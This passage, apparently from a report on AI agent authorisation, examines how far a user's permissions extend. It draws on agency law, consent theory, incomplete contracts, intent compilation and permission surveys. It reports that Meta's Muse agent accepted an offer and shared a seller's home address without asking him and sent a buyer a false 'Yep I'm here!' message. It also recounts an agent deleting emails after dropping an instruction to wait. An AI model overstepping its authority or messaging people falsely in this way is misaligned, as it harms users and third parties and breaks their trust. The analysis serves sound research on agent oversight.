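Even a complete log can't establish what the people in it meant. The click in the press email case shows that someone using the employee's account confirmed something, but not what they understood or intended. Bucci and colleagues make a related criticism of current frameworks, which can show that someone consented but not why. If Olga approved the deletion because she had confused the old folder with another one, the log would contain the same "yes" as if she had identified the folder correctly.

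## What the human meant: unstated limits and implied authority

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's personal AI agent, Muse, handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer for a computer keyboard, gave the buyer Robb's home address and agreed on an evening pickup, all without telling Robb. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* gives the times from Robb's screenshots. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m., and at 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied, "Yep I'm here!" The buyer left at 9:38 without the keyboard and gave Robb a negative rating.

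Robb at first said he had approved none of this. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* reports that, after going through the records with Meta, he added that he had chosen "Allow Always" over one-time permission when Muse requested permission during set-up to send automatic messages to buyers. The messages followed a template containing a pickup address that he had entered himself. He still expected Muse to check with him before it shared the address or accepted an offer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). Meta said it had found no breach of his privacy settings, and Mint reports that it promised a clearer permission prompt.

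For another item, Muse seemingly offered to accept $100 less than the minimum Robb had set, and Meta acknowledged the error. An evaluator could catch that mistake by comparing the offer with the minimum, but to judge the keyboard sale, she has to decide what "Allow Always" covered.

### What a reasonable agent would have understood

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others. Under its main American summary, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent has "actual authority" to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that she wishes it done. The principal doesn't have to name every act. Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that the agent also has implied authority to do what is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives.

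Sharing a pickup address is arguably incidental to selling something for collection, though a careful agent might first check that the seller wants the sale. Accepting the offer is harder to justify. An estate agent who is allowed to show a house and answer questions about it usually can't accept an offer without asking the owner. Muse also had no reason to think that Robb wanted a buyer to hear "Yep I'm here!" when it wasn't true.

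The assistance-game agents discussed earlier can use any evidence of what a human wants. Under agency law, however, an agent's belief about what the principal wants has to rest on something the principal conveyed. In the storage example, nobody has opened the folder for two years, which suggests that nobody will miss it, but the other team conveyed nothing to the agent by leaving it alone.

Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, what to sell or how to market it. Human agents sometimes have a duty to ask about such details, though every question takes up the principal's time and makes delegation less useful. They also must not exploit gaps in their instructions to benefit themselves or someone else without the principal's consent.

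These rules apply to Muse only by analogy, because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons. Kolt adds that it is unclear how to establish what an AI agent "knows". An evaluator could avoid that problem by asking what a competent person would have believed in Muse's place.

The rule that can bind a principal to outsiders after she withdraws an agent's authority is part of a wider doctrine called "apparent authority". It applies whenever her own conduct leads someone to reasonably believe that the agent may act for her, even if she never authorised the deal. The doctrine fits Muse's buyer imperfectly, because the messages came from Robb's account and the buyer couldn't tell which ones a person had written. SMARTmania reports that Robb suggested labelling them "Sent By Muse". Even if a court held Robb to the sale, it would be deciding who bears the loss, not whether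 Muse had permission.

### Mind or message

Some philosophers, including Larry Alexander and Heidi Hurd, hold that consent is a state of mind, so a person permits only what she means to permit, whatever she says or clicks. On this view, Robb permitted Muse to message buyers but not to accept an offer. If Muse reasonably misread him, it might still have an excuse, which would reduce its blame but not make the sale authorised. A model based on this view would have to record separately whether the agent had permission and whether it had good reason to think it did.

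In *The Scope of Consent* (2021), Tom Dougherty treats consent as behaviour that expresses a person's will about how someone else may act. He argues that its scope depends on evidence about how to interpret that behaviour, so the person's intentions alone don't settle what she permits. People use consent to justify their conduct to each other, and they can point to a message or a nod but not to an unexpressed thought.

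The evidence about what Robb authorised is mixed. He permitted messages, which is less than permitting sales. But he had set a minimum price for at least one item, which gives an agent some reason to think it may accept any higher offer.

If the scope of a permission depends on what the giver had in mind, an agent can interpret every available sign correctly and still act without permission. If it depends on the evidence of what she meant, a badly worded permission prompt can lead her to permit things she never meant to, and the company that writes the prompt may benefit from a broad reading. An agent choosing its next action can use only the evidence, but a company deciding whether to rewrite its prompt should also consider what users thought they were agreeing to.

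The meaning of "always" varies between products, so the word alone doesn't establish what a user has authorised. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, a user of the browser extension can choose to "always allow" actions on a site, but the agent will still ask before it downloads a file, grants an authorisation or enters potentially sensitive information. Someone used to that setting might reasonably expect an agent to ask before giving out a home address.

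Meta's software could have represented what Robb expected. A separate system called Sentinel allows each of Muse's proposed actions, blocks it or sends it to the user. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. Robb could in principle have let Muse send messages freely while keeping the decision on each sale for himself. Meta's executives worried that people asked to approve every small action would start approving without thinking.

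### Why people leave limits unstated

Robb could have told Muse at the start to ask before accepting offers. Economists who study incomplete contracts explain that people leave out instructions like this because a complete instruction would have to cover every case. Even ten yes-or-no facts about a sale, such as whether it is dark or whether the seller is at home, produce 1,024 cases.

Even a foreseeable case may not be worth mentioning. Suppose a bad pickup costs a seller 100 and happens once in 1,000 sales, and writing a rule to prevent it takes time worth 0.5. If he expects to make two sales, the rule saves him only 0.2 on average, so he is better off not writing it. His silence doesn't mean he would accept a bad pickup. If Meta wrote the same rule once for 100,000 sales, it would save sellers 10,000 in total on average. The company is therefore often better placed than the user to supply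 such limits.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare an AI's reward function to an incomplete contract. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its way. A human worker would walk round the vase, although nobody mentioned it, because law and custom supply terms the contract omits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers should build AI that can fill gaps in the same way.

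Some gaps are deliberate. Kolt notes that a principal may leave a decision open because she expects the agent to be better informed when the time comes. An agent therefore needs to work out whether she left the matter to its judgement or never thought of it.

Stating a limit helps only if the agent retains it. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a Meta researcher, Summer Yue, who told an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages. Her meaning was clear, so a better theory of interpretation would not have helped.

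### Four candidate rules

A modeller could turn each of these ideas into a rule. Let a be a possible action, m everything the principal has conveyed to the agent, and c the circumstances the agent can observe.

| Basis | The agent may do a if | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agency law | A competent agent, given m and c, would put the probability that she wishes a at θ or more | How competent people read similar instructions; a value for θ |
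| Consent as a state of mind | a is in G, the set of actions she meant to permit | Her own account, preferably from before the action |
| Consent as communication | a is in I(m, c), the best-supported reading of what she conveyed | The exact prompts and settings; how users understand them |
| Incomplete contracts | a is in E(m), the actions she allowed, if m covers the case; otherwise a is in N(c), the actions that law and custom allow | The norms of the setting; a way to tell whether m covers the case |

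The modeller adds the threshold θ, since the law requires a reasonable belief but gives no number. The choice of θ can determine whether an action is permitted. In Pochampally's experiment, when the user had not requested an action, 52.8% of the human annotators' votes favoured taking it. If a modeller treated that share as the probability that the user wanted the action, a θ of 50% would permit the average unrequested action, while a θ of 80% would forbid it.

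In the first section, two agents at different companies had the same model, but only one was allowed to delete the old folder. The agency-law and incomplete-contract rules can represent this difference if c includes each company's customs. But the agent must also be able to see those customs, and neither agent could.

### Closure gaps and delegation envelopes

A designer can also try to settle the doubtful points before the agent acts. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call this "intent compilation". The system turns a loose request into a contract with four parts:

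K = (S, E, M, I)

S describes what the user is asking for, E which evidence the agent may rely on, M which methods it may use, and I what it has authority to do. Armesto and Kolb's example is the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." S would include the traveller and her arrival deadline. E would require flight data less than 15 minutes old. M would require the agent to check company policy before it searches, and to release any held fare if it can't get approval. Under I, the agent could act alone only on domestic trips in the same cabin that cost at most $200 extra.

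Each part has a closure gap, which is the probability that it is still not specified well enough for the action in question:

Cᵢ = 1 − Pr(part i is specified well enough, given the contract and the history so far)

Suppose Muse had been 95% sure that it understood the job but only 40% sure of its authority to accept offers. The gaps would be 0.05 for S and 0.6 for I. Armesto and Kolb recommend closing the largest gap first. The agent should ask a question if the request is unclear, look for better sources if the evidence is poor, switch to an approved procedure if the method is in doubt, and seek approval if it lacks authority. Calculating the ideal price for the keyboard would not have helped Muse learn whether it could accept an offer. Armesto and Kolb predict that, when gaps are large, closing them will produce authorised actions with fewer resources than extra reasoning will. Their paper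 is conceptual and doesn't test this prediction.

The contract defines a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that satisfy all four parts:

D = {a in A : σ(a) and ε(a) and π(a) and ι(a)}

A is the set of available actions, and the four conditions come from S, E, M and I in that order. The agent may act alone inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must seek approval or do nothing outside it. But the formula doesn't define a boundary, because every action is either inside the envelope or outside it. In the travel example, the agent should ask about a fare near the cap, yet the sample code lets it act alone up to $200 and seek approval above that. A designer would have to add a boundary range, for instance by making the agent ask about any increase between $150 and $200.

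Often the agent can't be sure that an action meets the conditions. A second version of the envelope therefore includes an action if

Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R(a))

where R(a) is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. If each condition has an independent 97% chance of holding, all four hold with probability 0.97⁴, or 88.5%. With a threshold of 80% for holding a fare and 95% for buying a ticket, the agent may hold the fare but not buy the ticket.

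This version treats probable permission as permission. If the estimates are accurate, 11.5% of such holds will break at least one condition. That may be acceptable for a hold, because the agent can release it. It is less acceptable for giving out an address, which Tang and colleagues' permission ledger would not allow without verified consent.

Like Zhu and Wang's checker, an envelope also needs a condition on whole sequences of actions, for instance to stop one employee from both drafting and approving the same payment. In Robb's case, a reply about the keyboard, an address and a pickup time might each have seemed harmless, but together they sent a stranger to his home at night. Huang makes the same point about approval logs, which may record 47 approvals but not what they led to.

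An evaluator can test an envelope by rewording the request, without knowing exactly what the user meant. *Toward a Science of Intent* defines stability as 1 minus the average share of actions that change status between two wordings, counting only actions that at least one of them allows. Suppose an agent takes "always reply to buyers" to allow answering questions and sending the address, and takes "handle my messages" to also allow accepting offers and arranging pickups. Two of the four actions change status, so stability for this pair is 0.5. If users mean the same thing by both phrases, the agent must be misreading at least one. But high stability doesn't show that the agent is right, because it might misread every wording in the same way.

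### Whether anyone can verify intent

The probabilities in an envelope include estimates of what the user meant. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, by Bhatia and Neuman, argues that no check of such an estimate could be definitive. The paper distinguishes this argument from one based on Rice's theorem, which other researchers have applied to AI agents.

Nayebi shows that no algorithm can check every agent for corrigibility. By Rice's theorem, the same limit applies to any non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, even a precisely defined one such as never accepting less than the seller's minimum. But the theorem doesn't prevent a system from checking a specific action against a stated rule. To check a proposed sale, the system only has to compare the offer with the minimum.

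Bhatia and Neuman argue that intent has no formal definition and that nobody can observe it. A system can predict that a purchase will stay within budget and confirm this afterwards, but it can never confirm intent in that way. Users may give feedback, but the outcome affects what they say. If Robb had been at home and glad of the money, he might never have objected to the way Muse arranged the sale.

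The lack of a definition of intent is the weaker half of the argument, because a modeller can stipulate one. For example, a user intends an action if she would have said yes when asked just before it. This leaves out some of what people mean by intent, but researchers can test it. They could ask users to record which actions they would approve, hide the answers from the agent, and compare them with its estimates. Users would answer before seeing the results, so the outcome couldn't influence their answers.

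The point about observation is stronger. A recorded answer is only evidence of what someone meant, and people have no view on many things until they happen. Robb may never have considered whether Muse should tell buyers that he was at home. Researchers can therefore calibrate an agent's estimates against people's answers, but not against intent itself. This is a serious problem for a rule based on the principal's state of mind, but less so for one based on what she communicated, because the prompt and her reply are on record even if people disagree about how to read them.

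Bhatia and Neuman recommend that systems report whether an action follows the stated rules separately from an estimate, clearly marked as uncertain, of whether it matches what the user wanted. Their example of a misleading label is Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard and Google released in 2026. It cryptographically ties a purchase to limits on amount, merchant and time. It also carries the user's open-ended instructions but isn't presented as enforcing them. Bhatia and Neuman consider the engineering sound but think the name overstates what the standard does.

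They would set the required confidence mainly by whether an action can be undone. Muse would then need to be surer before giving out an address than before answering a question about the keyboard.

Stopping can also go against what the user wanted. In the paper's main example, an assistant pays a deposit to reserve a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification, and a security monitor halts the process. This enforces the user's limits, but she loses the deposit. She might have preferred to negotiate or even to hand over the data, so Bhatia and Neuman want the system to let her choose before it stops.

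### What people permit when asked

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, surveyed 205 adults in the United States about sharing data and removed two for invalid responses. Each participant helped to train an imaginary personal assistant in areas such as travel, health and finance. In 20 permission questions, they could choose to always share the data, share it but be asked next time, refuse but be asked next time, or never share it. In five of the questions, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need.

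Wu and colleagues call sharing unnecessary data over-permissioning and withholding necessary data under-permissioning. Of their participants, 97.0% over-permissioned at least once and 91.1% under-permissioned at least once. Nine in ten over-permissioned on at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. Nobody answered appropriately every time, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of the data types. When participants wrongly believed that data was needed, they shared it about 78% of the time.

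These rates measure answers against what the researchers judged each task to need, so they don't show how often people permitted something they didn't want. For example, participants withheld a child's name in 65.1% of requests. Withholding it counts as an error if the task needed the name, but the participants may have intended to withhold it.

Participants also often wanted to be asked again. When they recognised that data was necessary, they chose "always share" 41.8% of the time and "yes, but ask me next time" 47.1% of the time. Robb expected something closer to the second option, although he had chosen the first.

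Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict people's decisions from their earlier answers, their background and the choices of similar users. It was right 85.1% of the time. But they trained and tested it only on "always" and "never" answers, so it can't predict when someone would want to be asked.

Its accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because a program that allowed every request would have been right in 69.3% of the 7,563 decisions. Without any record of a user's past answers, the model was right 66.9% of the time, though unlike that program it did reject many requests. With the full record, it still allowed 15.2% of the requests that people had refused permanently, or roughly 350 of 2,319. In the quarter of cases where it was most confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, which suggests letting it decide those cases and leaving the rest to the user.

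A company could set one default for everyone, as the incomplete-contract rule suggests, but this would work only for some data. Participants largely agreed about sharing their music listening history, but they split almost evenly on account credentials and employment details, so any single default for those two would be wrong for nearly half of them. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the same data, concludes that systems should infer permissions for each person and context.

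All these choices were hypothetical, and the researchers deliberately made participants think about privacy first. People setting up a real agent in a hurry may share more.

### When principals disagree

Robb was the only person giving Muse instructions about his listings, but an agent at work may have several principals who want different things. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes one simple arrangement, in which a user can let ChatGPT approve low-risk actions automatically unless an account, workspace, app or connection policy overrides this setting.

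OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives a more general ranking of instructions by source. In its late-2025 version, OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the models, and then those from users. Text in web pages and tool outputs has no authority by default. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, likewise names Anthropic, "operators" (businesses that build on Claude) and users as principals, generally trusted in that order. The order isn't strict, because operators may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests.

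If every principal only sets limits, the agent needs no ranking. It can restrict itself to actions that all of them allow:

P = P_developer ∩ P_operator ∩ P_user

An agent needs a ranking when two principals make incompatible demands. Suppose the company that runs the storage agent forbids it from deleting another team's folder without the owner's approval, and a user tells it to delete one anyway. Under both documents, the company's rule prevails.

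If the user says to delete the folder and Olga, who manages the team that owns it, says to keep it, ranking people by role doesn't resolve the conflict, because both are users. Anthropic's constitution allows an operator to give different users authority over different matters. A modeller could represent this as a function that maps each action to the person whose decision counts. For deleting the folder, that would be Olga. If another AI agent without that authority reports that Olga has agreed to the deletion, then under the constitution Claude should treat the message as a report of an approval, not as the approval itself.

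Some people affected by an agent aren't in the ranking. Muse's buyer wasted an evening because of a false message, but he wasn't one of its principals. The Los Angeles Times quotes Veronica Rivera, a privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, who points out that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads what friends and family sent, "even if they never explicitly agreed to that". The account holder can let the agent open the inbox, but it isn't clear that she can consent for her friends and family.

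Both companies also rank their own rules above the user's instructions. Human agents owe their principal a duty of loyalty, and Kolt doubts that AI agents built by profit-seeking companies show users comparable loyalty. A company has good reasons to stop users from directing its agent to cause harm, but the same ranking would let it favour its own interests over those of users, for instance by using their confidential information to train new models.

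After the failed pickup, Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to another one, and it said it would. Unless Meta's software stores that instruction as a permission for Sentinel to enforce, the instruction depends on Muse remembering it and interpreting it as Robb meant it.
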